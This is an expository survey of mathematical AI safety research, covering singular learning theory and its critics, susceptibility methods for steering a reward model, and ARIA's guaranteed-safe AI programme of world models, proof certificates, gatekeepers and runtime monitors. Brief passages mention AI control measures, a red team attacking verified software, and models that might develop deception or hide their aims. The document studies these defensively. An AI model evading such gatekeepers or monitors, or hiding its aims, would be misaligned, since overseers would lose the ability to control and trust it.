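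Each can be written as the average of a product of many random factors. ARC's method multiplies in one factor at a time and then simplifies the result, keeping the parts that will matter most once the remaining factors are multiplied in. Linear algebra identifies those parts if the problem has enough symmetry. The method roughly matches or beats sampling on the first two problems but does worse than sampling on permanents.

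The theory of Gelfand pairs covers both the planes and the logical formulas. It belongs to representation theory, which studies symmetry through linear algebra. A second approach to the formulas uses Fourier analysis of functions on strings of bits. Cumulant propagation uses probability, orthogonal polynomials and combinatorics, and the work on trained two-layer networks uses tensor networks, which are common in physics. The search for structure involves cryptography and Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object.

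A mathematician can work on many of these problems without knowing much about AI. Each is precisely stated, and a solution succeeds if it does at least as well as sampling. Winer considers this research extremely easy to divide up. He suggests asking one academic to extend the MLP result to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and another to study Turing machines or a system from condensed matter physics. ARC says it still learns something important from each new case. The problems of real data are not yet ready to be shared out because they take too much background to explain to an outsider.

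## The case for singular learning theory: reading a network through the geometry of its training

The Alignment Research Center expects to have to watch a network's training to explain the result. Timaeus starts from a similar idea but uses different mathematics. Its researchers study the loss landscape, the surface formed by plotting the loss at every setting of the weights. Training moves a network downhill on this surface. Singular learning theory connects the shape of the surface around a solution to the solution's complexity. Timaeus hopes to use the shape to learn when a network acquires a new ability or value, and which training data are responsible.

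### Why counting weights goes wrong

Statisticians have long compared models of different sizes with the Bayesian information criterion. For a model with d adjustable numbers and an average loss of L on n data points, the score is

nL + (d/2) log n

where log is the natural logarithm. A lower score is better. The first term measures how badly the model fits the data, and the second is a charge for complexity.

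A network with 500,000 weights, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, might classify every training image correctly and with certainty, so that L is 0. Its complexity penalty is 250,000 × log 50,000, or about 2.7 million. A model with no weights, which gives each of the ten digits a probability of one in ten, has no penalty and a loss of log 10 per image, or about 115,000 in total. By this criterion, guessing is much better than using the trained network. In practice, networks of this size recognise new digits well, and adding weights usually improves them.

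The criterion assumes that exactly one setting of the weights fits best, and that the loss rises in every direction from it, like the sides of a bowl. Neither is true of a neural network. If a neuron computes a × ReLU(bx), you can double b and halve a without changing its output. You can also swap two neurons, along with their connections, without changing the network's output. If nothing later in the network uses a neuron's output, you can change its incoming weights however you like. The best settings therefore form curves and surfaces that may cross one another, and the loss is flat along them. Statisticians call such models singular.

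### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe replaced d/2 with a number called the learning coefficient, λ. It measures how quickly good settings of the weights become scarce as the standard for "good" gets stricter. Let K(w) be the amount by which the loss at w exceeds the lowest possible loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of settings with K(w) ≤ ε. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

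Here c is a constant and m is a whole number, the multiplicity, which matters much less than λ.

With a single weight and K = w², the good settings lie between −√ε and √ε. Their volume is 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If K = w⁴, they lie between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. For ε = 0.0001, the first interval has length 0.02 and the second has length 0.2. The flatter valley holds a larger volume of good settings and has a smaller λ. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. In an ordinary bowl, each of the d weights adds 1/2, so λ is the classical d/2.

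*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), an invitation to mathematicians, gives an example with two weights, K = a²b². This is the loss of a tiny network that computes abx and should learn to output zero. The loss is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the solutions form a cross. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, about 5.6% of all settings have K ≤ 0.0001, compared with 0.008% for the ordinary bowl K = a² + b². The cross has a λ of 1/2, the same as a bowl with one weight instead of two.

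### The free energy formula

Watanabe's main theorem is about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights instead of settling on one. It starts with the prior and multiplies each setting's probability by exp(−nL(w)), which is larger for settings that fit the data better. Rescaling the results to total 1 gives the posterior. The free energy F of a region of weight space is minus the logarithm of the region's total before rescaling, so the region with the lowest F has the most posterior probability.

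The volume law explains what F should be. Settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the best keep most of their probability, and the rest lose nearly all of it. The total for a region is therefore roughly e^(−nL) × V(1/n), and V(1/n) is roughly n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives

F ≈ nL + λ log n

The full theorem includes smaller terms that depend on m and on the prior. It also gives the learner's average error on new data from the same source, which is about λ/n.

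The formula implies a trade-off between fit and simplicity that changes with the amount of data. Suppose solution A's loss is 0.001 higher than solution B's, but its λ is 5 lower. With n data points, A loses 0.001n through its worse fit and gains 5 log n through its simplicity. The two are equal when n/log n = 5,000, at about n = 54,500. Ignoring the smaller terms, the odds are about 60 to 1 in favour of A at 50,000 data points and about 150 to 1 in favour of B at 60,000. This sudden switch resembles a phase transition in physics, such as the freezing of water.

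### Estimating λ near trained weights

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network. Lau, Furman and colleagues, in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), proposed estimating it by sampling around the weights w* that training has reached. The result is called the local learning coefficient because it describes one solution and its surroundings. The estimate is

λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

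The usual sampler is a small change to ordinary training:

1. Start at the trained weights w*.
2. Take a step of gradient descent, add random noise to every weight, and pull the weights slightly back towards w*.
3. Repeat many times and record the loss.
4. Put the average loss into the formula.

The estimate is small in a flat valley, where the noise can carry the weights a long way without raising the loss much, and larger in a steep one, where even small movements raise the loss sharply. The method gives the right answers in the one-weight examples. If the sampler visits each w with probability proportional to exp(−tw²), where t = n/log n, the average of tw² is exactly 1/2. Replacing w² with w⁴ gives an average of exactly 1/4.

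### Finding stages in small networks

Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms in a network by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of its weights saved at many points during training. One method is to estimate λ at each checkpoint and look for periods when the loss falls and λ rises, which might mean that new structure has formed.

The first test, by Chen and colleagues in 2023, used a toy model of superposition, a small network that must store and reconstruct more features than it has numbers to store them in. With two numbers per input, it can give each feature a direction in the plane. Five features might form a regular pentagon. When two adjacent features are active, they interfere, and the network reads each as 1.31 instead of 1. Chen and colleagues found that both Bayesian learning and gradient descent moved from arrangements with high loss and low λ to arrangements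 with lower loss and higher λ.

In 2024, Hoogland and colleagues trained small transformers, some on text and others on simple regression problems. Carroll, one of the team, explained that they probed the geometry of the loss landscape and found that the ability to learn from earlier parts of the input emerged in discrete stages. The text model, which had two layers and about three million weights, first learned which words tend to follow which, then common phrases, and later how to continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

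A "refined" version of the coefficient lets the sampler change only one part of the network. George Wang and colleagues applied it to attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. In a two-layer transformer, heads that began alike developed different values of the coefficient as they took on different roles. In an interview, *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (Filan, 2024), Hoogland said the team used these measurements to find a previously unknown circuit that handles multigrams, or groups of words that tend to occur together. This discovery is stronger evidence for the method than a match with known stages.

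### Stages in a reinforcement learner

In January 2026, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. They replaced loss with regret, the difference between the best possible expected reward and what the agent gets. They proved a version of the free energy formula for a Bayesian reinforcement learner, under conditions that hold, for example, when the environment has no randomness and the network can represent an optimal policy.

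They then trained an ordinary network with 15 convolutional layers to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. There are only 14,520 possible states, so they could calculate the regret exactly. In one run the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. Finally it went straight to the cheese.

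At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimate of λ rose. In the first phase the estimate was about 28 and varied little over 25 runs. In the last phase it drifted downwards in every run although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, so the network was apparently reorganising itself in a way that no test of its behaviour would have revealed.

The predicted pattern appeared even though the experiment used ordinary gradient-based training. But the experiment's world was very small, and the researchers chose it because they expected it to have distinct phases.

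### Susceptibilities, or "spectroscopy"

λ is a single number, so it cannot reveal what a network has learned. Since 2025, much of the work has moved to susceptibilities, which measure how a network would respond to a small change in its training data.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether giving one training example more weight would improve the network at some other task. Retraining the network for each example would be far too expensive. Instead, researchers sample settings near the trained weights, as they do for λ, and record the loss on the example and the loss on the task for each. If the settings that do well on the example also tend to do well on the task, then more weight on the example should help. In symbols, the susceptibility is

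χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ − L]

where φ is the quantity of interest, ℓ is the loss on the example, L is the average loss on the training data, and Cov is the covariance over the samples. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, explain why this covariance equals the rate at which φ changes as the data change. Physicists use the same relation to predict how a material will respond to a magnetic field from its fluctuations when there is no field.

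In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon, Murfet and colleagues measured how the components of a language model respond when one word in one context gets more weight. They found clusters of words that produce similar responses in Pythia-14M, an open model with 14 million weights, and the clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. According to Levine, related methods have since found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a model of that size. He says developmental interpretability has so far had only preliminary validation.

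These methods are hard to validate on a language model because nobody knows its true structure. In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) therefore studied simple abstract computers whose workings they could inspect. They proved that symmetries in a machine's algorithm produce symmetries in its table of susceptibilities. They also compared 38,019 machines that all gave the same answers on a set of test strings. Machines that kept accepted and rejected strings in separate internal states formed a large cluster of their own, which showed that the method could distinguish mechanisms even when the test answers were identical.

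The most practical result so far is a repair to a reward model, the kind of network that scores a chatbot's answers during training. Reward models tend to favour long answers with headings and lists. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) calculated a susceptibility for each of the 74,508 training comparisons for a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, Google's nine-billion-parameter model. They then reweighted the comparisons to reduce the bias and retrained the model. On benchmark questions where the better answer is the plainer one, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. The published method that Wang and colleagues consider closest to theirs gained up to 13.2 points, on a different model. Other researchers have achieved state-of-the-art resistance to such biases by selecting 26 million training comparisons from a pool of 40 million, which takes more resources.

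Accuracy fell by 14 points on questions where the better answer is also the more elaborate one, and the overall score hardly changed. Accuracy fell most on harmless requests that sound dangerous, dropping from 96.3% to 52.2% in the easy version of this category. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to a small group of comparisons in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed the cause by experiment. A second version of the repair, with separate targets for each subject, raised the overall score by 1.7 points.

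They used the same benchmark to set the target and to measure success, so some of the gain may be specific to it. The score on a second benchmark, which they also consulted when choosing their settings, fell by 1.4 points. Still, the new weights also reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters without being recalculated, which suggests that the method detected something about the data as well as about one network.

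### How this could make AI safer

Two networks can fit their training data equally well through different mechanisms, and testing them on more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. In one well-known experiment, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right end of the level. The agent appeared to have learned to fetch the coin, but when researchers moved the coin, it still ran to the right.

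Timaeus describes a chain from the training data to the loss landscape, then to the network's internal structure, and finally to its behaviour. If researchers understood each link, developers could choose data that produce the structure they want. The free energy formula shows how this might work for a Bayesian learner. Suppose "run right" has a λ that is 5 lower than that of "fetch the coin", and adds only 0.0001 to the average loss because the coin is rarely elsewhere. The learner will then favour "run right" until it has seen about 670,000 examples. If the developers move the coin ten times as often, the difference in loss rises to 0.001 and the learner switches after about 54,500 examples.

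When it launched, Timaeus hoped that detecting transitions would lead to tools that stop a model from developing dangerous capabilities or values. A developer could pause training when λ jumps, examine what has formed, and change the data before the network builds on it.

### Skalse's criticism

A two-week summit in Berkeley, announced in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023), introduced many alignment researchers to the theory. Joar Skalse attended, and in November 2023 he published *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He accepted the theorems but denied that they explain why neural networks generalise (do well on new data).

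He argued that a small λ need not mean a simple function, and that whether it does depends on how the weights encode functions. He described a machine with 15 parameters that represents polynomials, in which the constant term is a single parameter and the coefficient of x⁴ is a product of five. He argued that a Bayesian learner would favour the function x⁴ over a simpler function that fits the data equally well, because many changes to the parameters leave x⁴ unchanged. The machine should therefore generalise badly, even though it meets the theory's assumptions.

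Murfet was not sure that λ came out this way in the 15-parameter example, but he agreed that one could build a machine with the property. He thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with far more weights than it seems to need can generalise at all, but said it was far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on real data. Skalse replied that he could not have described his own criticism better. Murfet also conceded that some popular accounts of the theory had misled readers.

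This was a real retreat from what some enthusiasts believed in 2023, but it did not undermine the safety programme. Murfet said he saw the theory's value in explaining phase transitions and emergent structure, and Skalse also expected it to be useful there.

They disagreed more about the theorem's assumption that n is very large. Skalse considers that case uninteresting because older theory already shows that any reasonable learner generalises with unlimited data. Murfet regards the amount of data needed as an empirical question, and said the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well with relatively few data points in the toy model. Dmitry Vaintrob made the objection more precise in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. A network has so many weights that the error in the approximation can be enormous at any realistic amount of data, perhaps exponentially large in the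 number of weights, and success with a toy model does not answer this objection.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian

Developers train large networks by gradient descent, not Bayesian learning. Gradient descent follows a single path and ends at a single point, and no one has proved that it selects solutions as the Bayesian posterior does.

Skalse does not consider this a serious problem, because experiments suggest that gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling. Murfet thinks the two differ more than Skalse believes. Another participant in their discussion pointed out that networks trained to do addition on a clock face sometimes memorise the answers even though a general method exists. He thought this was impossible to explain without distinguishing gradient descent from Bayesian sampling.

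Chen and colleagues proposed that each sudden change during training has a Bayesian phase transition behind it. The staircases in the mouse experiment fit this idea, but sudden changes alone are weak evidence for it. A deep linear network, which only multiplies by one grid of weights after another, also learns in steps. The strength a of each pattern it learns obeys an equation of the form

da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

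where s is the pattern's final strength and τ sets the pace. When a is tiny, it grows slowly. It then rises quickly and levels off at s. This follows from gradient descent alone, without any mention of a posterior. The distinctive prediction of singular learning theory is that λ should rise at each step.

Even that prediction is hard to state exactly. On the plateaus between steps, a deep linear network sits near a saddle point, where the loss still falls in some directions. The local learning coefficient is not defined at such a point. Levine's open problems for mathematicians include finding the right definition and proving or refuting the staircase pattern for these networks.

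In practice, researchers avoid asking how a network reached its weights. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) explains that they treat the neighbourhood of any point on the training path as its own small Bayesian model and use that model to study the network. This is a reasonable way to measure a network, but it can't explain why training led to that point.

### Do the estimates measure λ?

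The most careful examination of the estimates at scale comes from outside Timaeus. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied Pythia-1B at 154 points in its training. They chose a task with a known solution method, matching opening and closing brackets. They then intervened on components, without using any geometry, to identify 26 of the model's 144 components as the circuit responsible.

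They found that, with standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times the weight's typical size, so the samples no longer described the region around the trained model. If they strengthened the pull towards the trained weights enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected little except the pull.

Ji and colleagues then restricted their samples to settings that preserved the model's predictions. Within this region the loss was shaped almost exactly like a bowl. At one representative setting, effects beyond ordinary curvature made up about 0.03% of the estimate. The estimate also kept growing as they made the measurement more sensitive, rather than settling on a definite value, because the loss surface has directions of every degree of steepness.

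These results make it doubtful that the figures for large models are values of Watanabe's λ, but the figures may still be useful. On the bracket task, removing components with higher estimates tended to do more damage, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on natural text containing brackets. The standard sampler also detected the model's growing ability to locate the last unmatched bracket, which none of the stricter measurements did.

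Better calibration of the samplers used to estimate the learning coefficient λ would help. Researchers can check a sampler on deep linear networks because mathematicians have exact formulas for λ there, but they have no known correct value to check against for language models.

### How far this is from safety

A small λ does not indicate whether a network does what its developers want. As Levine points out, the theory does not guarantee that the selected solution is the intended behaviour rather than a shortcut that imitates it. In the coin example, the simpler policy is the wrong one. It is also unknown whether solutions with small λ are easier for people to understand.

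When it launched, Timaeus itself identified the strongest critique of developmental interpretability, which is that transitions exist but perhaps too few of the important structures form in them. Murfet said the programme could fail if training has a handful of large transitions that anyone can see without new theory, others so small that finding them takes enormous computing power, and little in between. If deception develops in the small ones, the method would be of little help.

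The shift towards susceptibilities is partly an answer, since susceptibilities do not depend on transitions. Wang and colleagues defend their work on reward models as a test of the larger problem. If developers can't control a trivial preference for long answers, they have little reason to expect control over anything more important. The experiment was encouraging, but it relied on a benchmark that already measured the fault, and nobody has such a benchmark for a model that hides its aims.

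### Which steps need algebraic geometry

Watanabe's theorem depends on Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 result that a change of coordinates can always turn a complicated crossing of surfaces into a simple one, like the cross in the two-weight example. In the new coordinates, λ is easy to read off. Algebraic geometers already knew λ as the real log canonical threshold. Extending the theorem to new kinds of learning, as Elliott and colleagues did for reinforcement learning, requires the same methods and advanced probability.

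Calculating λ exactly also requires specialists, who have not got far towards real networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) presents an algorithm that works for any polynomial loss with two weights. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) proves upper bounds on λ, but not exact values, for somewhat more realistic models.

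The rest of the work requires less geometry. Proving that a sampler converges is a problem in probability and statistics. The theory of susceptibilities comes mostly from statistical physics, and computing them requires covariances, linear algebra and a lot of code. Estimating λ at a checkpoint takes a modified training loop. According to MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*, the two men supervise a research stream with both theoretical and empirical projects, most of which are expected to combine theory and experiment. Applicants do not need deep expertise in singular learning theory, though shallow familiarity helps.

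## The case for guaranteed-safe AI: proofs about a system and its surroundings

ARC and Timaeus are trying to understand what a network learns in training. Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI instead specify what must never happen in some part of the world, such as a power grid, and look for a proof that an AI system running it will not let that happen. The proof does not have to explain what the network has learned or why, but it does require a mathematical description of the power grid, and critics doubt that anyone can write a good enough one.

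### World model, specification and verifier

David Dalrymple and colleagues described the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper of May 2024. It has three parts:

1. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
2. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
3. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, and produces a certificate that other people can check.

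The specification can allow some risk, for example by requiring that the chance of a blackout in any year stay below one in 10,000. The verifier can also provide a weaker guarantee than a full proof.

Dalrymple had already made the case for such guarantees in ARIA's first thesis for its Safeguarded AI programme, in February 2024. Like ARC, he started from the fact that clean test results reveal little about untested inputs. He added that users can build a model into larger programs that call it repeatedly, in far more ways than anyone could test. He wanted a different kind of statement:

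for every C in I, P(harm | C) ≤ p

Here C is one set of starting conditions, I is the infinite family of all plausible ones, and p is the highest acceptable probability of harm. A proof can establish that the probability of harm is at most p for every C in I, which no number of tests can do.

His means of getting there was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that lets another AI system act only within agreed limits. ARIA compared the assurance it wanted with what people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The work would go as follows:

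1. AI models help human experts write the world model and the specification, and teams of people audit both.
2. AI models search for a proof that the agent meets the specification. A proof checker, which is itself formally verified, accepts or rejects the result.
3. Developers adapt a powerful AI model into a network that is easier to prove things about, using step 2 to verify it.

Because the checker verifies the proof, people don't need to trust the AI that finds it. They still have to trust the world model, so Dalrymple insisted on a modelling language that humans can read.

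He also had a political aim. He used a simple game-theoretic model to consider whether the main players in AI would agree to use superhuman systems only with such guarantees. He thought they expected this route to take about 30 years and to earn about 3% of what unconstrained AI would. With those expectations, no player would want to cooperate. If a successful demonstration changed the expectations to 13 years and 6%, cooperating would become each player's best choice, as long as that player expected the others to cooperate too.

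### A certificate worked by hand

Suppose a controller keeps a chemical tank near its target temperature. Let x(t) be the deviation from the target, in degrees, after t minutes. Each minute the controller removes a fifth of the deviation, while the weather and the pumps add a disturbance w of at most one degree either way:

x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + w, with |w| ≤ 1

This equation is the world model. The specification is that the deviation must never exceed 10 degrees.

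The certificate is the set of temperatures with |x| ≤ 5. If the temperature is in this set, a minute later the deviation is at most 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5, so the temperature is still in the set. A tank that starts in the set therefore never leaves it, and never comes near 10, under any possible sequence of disturbances, however long.

Somebody had to choose the number 5. The set |x| ≤ 4 doesn't work, because a tank at 4 degrees could reach 4.2. Anyone can find a suitable set for this example in a minute or two, but a neural network that controls a power grid might involve thousands of variables. A proof certificate is useful because it takes much less effort to check than to find.

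Suppose the real disturbance can reach 3 degrees. A tank that starts at 5 may go to 7, then 8.6, 9.88 and 10.904, so it breaks the limit in the fourth minute. If the disturbance stays at 3, the deviation approaches 15. The proof contains no mistake and the checker would still accept it, but the world model was wrong.

Guarantees about random systems need a different kind of certificate. If the disturbance w follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it can be very large, so no limit will hold forever and the guarantee has to be a probability over some period. Consider the quantity x². Its average value one minute later is 0.64x² + 1, which is at most x² + 1, so x² rises by at most 1 per minute on average. The tank breaks the limit when x² reaches 100. If it starts exactly on target, the chance of this happening in the first ten minutes is at most 10/100, or 10%, by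 a standard theorem.

Subtracting the number of minutes elapsed from x² gives a quantity that never rises on average, which mathematicians call a supermartingale. The certificate is valid but very loose, since the true probability is below one in a hundred million. A better function than x² would give a tighter bound. For complicated systems, ARIA proposes training a neural network to be the function. The checker can stay small however elaborate the search for that function becomes.

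### Why ARIA paid for category theory

Unlike the tank, which has one temperature and one equation, a power grid has switches that are either on or off, voltages that vary continuously, and demand that depends on the weather. Engineers use separate mathematical languages for these, including differential equations for continuous change and Markov processes for random change. ARIA did not want to choose one, because that would limit what the programme could apply to. It also could not treat each system alone. In an example from its first thesis, a lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity, so the models of the epidemic and the grid have to fit together.

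In April 2024, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Theory Call for proposals* therefore asked researchers for mathematical representations that computers could use in practice, with exact rules for what each expression means. The set of a system's possible states only had to be "σ-compact", which means that a sequence of compact pieces covers it, as the intervals from −1 to 1, −2 to 2, −3 to 3 and so on cover the number line. The set could therefore be infinite, and its states did not have to be describable by any finite list of numbers. The language also had to express two kinds of uncertainty that appear in the tank example. The condition |w| ≤ 1 gives only the range of possible disturbances, while the normal distribution also gives their probabilities.

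Category theory suits this task because it describes how things combine and ignores most of what they are made of. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, with a rule for composing one arrow with the next. In one common use, the objects are kinds of signal, the arrows are systems that turn one kind into another, and composing two arrows means connecting the output of one system to the input of the next. The same rules can apply to electronic circuits, computer programs and random processes, so a theorem about connecting systems needs to be proved only once.

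ARIA wanted to connect certified parts without having to certify the whole from the beginning. Take the tank above, without its outside disturbances, and add a second tank whose deviation y follows y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + v. If |v| is at most 1, the second tank stays within 2 degrees of its target, because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. Now let each tank disturb the other:

w = y/2 and v = x/5

The first tank's certificate assumes that w is at most 1, which holds as long as the second tank stays within 2 degrees. The second tank's certificate assumes that v is at most 1, which holds as long as the first tank stays within 5 degrees. The argument is sound even though each certificate relies on the other tank staying safe, because each minute depends only on the minute before. If both tanks start in their safe sets, both stay there.

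Checking the connection is essential because each tank's certificate assumes that its disturbances are small enough. If w were y instead of y/2, the second tank could disturb the first by 2 degrees, and the first certificate would no longer apply. The combined system would then be unstable. A small deviation would eventually grow by about 12% a minute, and the tanks would overheat.

Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning. In April 2026 Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who both lead ARIA-funded projects, published *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that never increases as a system runs, so researchers can use it to prove that the system is stable. ARIA cites the paper, among other works, for its current plans. ARIA's most ambitious comparison is with Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, on which software engineers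 later built SQL, the standard database language.

### What the money bought

ARIA split the programme into several parts, each with its own call for proposals. The number of application teams below comes from the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), and the other details come from ARIA.

| Part | Task | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
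| Theory | Define the common mathematical language | 22 projects | ARIA |
| Platform and interfaces | Build software for writing, storing and checking models and proofs | £14.2 million | ARIA |
| Social and legal questions | Connect specifications with public values and law | Six teams | ARIA |
| Machine learning | Adapt AI models to write world models and find proofs | One grant of £18 million | ARIA |
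| Applications, first phase | Prepare the ground for use in industry | Nine teams | University of Oxford |

The theory teams were to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages. Nine of the 22 projects on ARIA's list have a term from category theory in their titles. Others use probability, logic or the theory of programming languages. Vanessa Kosoy's project on learning-theoretic AI safety is closer to MIRI's older work on idealised agents.

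Sam Staton's project at Oxford, *Employing Categorical Probability Towards Safe AI*, received £682,000, according to the University of Oxford. Categorical probability treats random processes as arrows that can be connected. For example, a weather forecast might feed a model of electricity demand, which feeds a model of the grid. The theory gives rules for connecting these processes and for copying or discarding their results, and the rules apply whether the quantities are discrete or continuous. Two other Oxford projects received £234,000 and £85,000, so some of these grants would pay for a small research group and others for little more than one researcher.

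Mirco Giacobbe's project at the University of Birmingham is about supermartingale certificates for temporal logic. Temporal logic can express statements about the order of events, such as "whenever the alarm sounds, the valve eventually closes". A temperature limit is a much simpler requirement, and the tank's certificate could not prove the statement about the valve.

The application teams started from particular industries. HASH, a start-up, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built mathematical models of the processes they described. According to ARIA, HASH is now working with industrial partners to test tools that could cut costs and deliver more medicines on time. Building a world model starts with finding out how the work is really done, which mathematics alone can't establish.

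### Can anyone write the world model?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that advocates of guaranteed-safe AI underestimate this problem. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, it would be very hard to obtain models and measurements accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about AI in the real world. Dickson wrote that engineers have known about such limits for decades, and he was puzzled that leading advocates of verification had mostly dismissed them.

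Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic made a similar point about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said some of the proposals would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists do not know what much of human RNA does, and the proofs would also require quantum chemistry.

Dickson wrote that most advocates of guaranteed-safe AI believed they could get failure rates of 0% for complex AI software in the physical world. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, replied that this was inaccurate, because a specification can state an acceptable probability of harm. He was right about the position paper, but his reply doesn't answer Dickson's main objection, because a probability calculated from a wrong world model is wrong too. If the random disturbance to the tank has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the same method's upper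 limit on the chance of overheating within ten minutes rises from 10% to 90%.

In her 2025 paper *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann called the critiques by Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds the two most substantive she knew of. She defended only one particular use of formal methods.

First, a world model can be conservative instead of accurate. A "sound over-approximation" allows for everything that can happen, and usually for much that can't. If the disturbance to the tank is at most W, the deviation stays within 5W, so the limit of 10 degrees holds for any W up to 2. Engineers who believe the true maximum is about 1, but aren't sure, can assume 2 and still have their guarantee.

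A model can, however, be too cautious to be useful. If the engineers had to allow for a disturbance of 3, they could not certify any limit below 15, and the factory might be unable to operate. A cautious enough model of a city or a cell might allow for almost any outcome, so that no useful system could be proved safe. One commenter on Ammann's reply called it "risible" to claim that over-approximations could be feasible without being empty in this way. The tank example doesn't settle that dispute, because engineers can measure the tank's disturbance as a single number, and no one has a comparable number for the ways an AI system might influence people.

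The second idea is to keep checking the world model while the system runs. A monitor can compare each new temperature with the prediction. If a tank at 5 degrees jumps to 7, the disturbance must have been 3 degrees, so the model is wrong and a backup controller should take over. In the example above, this would happen three minutes before the tank broke its limit. The same commenter thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. This seems unfair, because the guarantee depends on an assumption that the monitor tests. But monitoring works only if the first unexpected disturbance is small enough for the system to survive. A sudden disturbance of 7 degrees would take the tank from 5 to 11 before the backup controller could take over.

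Specifications can also be much harder to write than "never exceed 10 degrees." A specification for an AI adviser to a government would have to define harm, set an acceptable level of risk, and determine whose preferences count. ARIA's six social and legal teams work on such questions. ARIA acknowledges that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will most need to check the specifications and assumptions.

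ARIA had designed its programme partly to answer such doubts by demonstration. It planned to use machine learning to build a controller that would beat existing ones in performance and resilience and have a verifiable limit on risk. It then hoped to get an organisation to use such a system in its real operations. Because of the changes that began in late 2025, neither demonstration will take place as planned.

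### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

ARIA dropped the machine-learning work first. It had funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare proposals for the £18 million grant, which was to go to a non-profit organisation. The proposals were due on 1 October 2025. Near the deadline, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. He now expected many of the necessary abilities to appear in frontier AI models anyway. In an interview with ARIA that November, he said the agency's chief technology officer had replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" They stopped it and moved the £18 million to tooling, which covers theory, platform, interfaces and social questions.

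ARIA then changed the applications. The first-phase teams could finish their projects, and a few that had made exceptional progress might receive extensions, but the agency dropped the planned second phase. ARIA had meant the programme to show that a gatekeeper would be a much safer way to release powerful AI than a general-purpose chat interface. Because a gatekeeper restrains only the agents whose owners choose to use one, this made sense only as long as companies might keep the most dangerous models off the open market. ARIA concluded that AI progress had proved that hypothesis false.

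The new priority was to protect the systems that a dangerous AI, or a criminal using one, might attack. Many power grids, water systems and air traffic control systems now send signals over the internet instead of dedicated wires. Dalrymple's leading idea in November 2025 was a formally verified firewall. In 2026 he became the programme's technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped to run it from the start, became director.

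Her thesis of May 2026 also gives up much of the political aim. ARIA now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and concentrates on making society more resilient. Success would no longer require putting powerful AI inside a system of guarantees, as the 2024 plan intended. The guarantees would instead protect what powerful AI outside that system might damage.

That month ARIA offered £20 million for cybersecurity. It asked for three to six "blue teams", funded at about £2.5–3.5 million each, to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and one independent red team to attack the results. In each eight-week cycle, the blue teams build and verify for six weeks, face attacks for one week, and spend the last week choosing a harder target.

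One of ARIA's sample targets applies the three parts of a guarantee to software. The target is the control layer that companies often add to WireGuard, a widely used system for encrypted connections, to decide which devices may connect to which. The world model includes attackers who tamper with the control layer's messages, try to enrol a device without permission, or take over a legitimate device. The specification is that only authorised devices can find and reach the resources the access policy allows them, even as operators add devices, change keys and withdraw permissions. The proof would cover every state the control layer can enter, assuming that WireGuard's encryption works and that whoever issues the devices' identities is honest.

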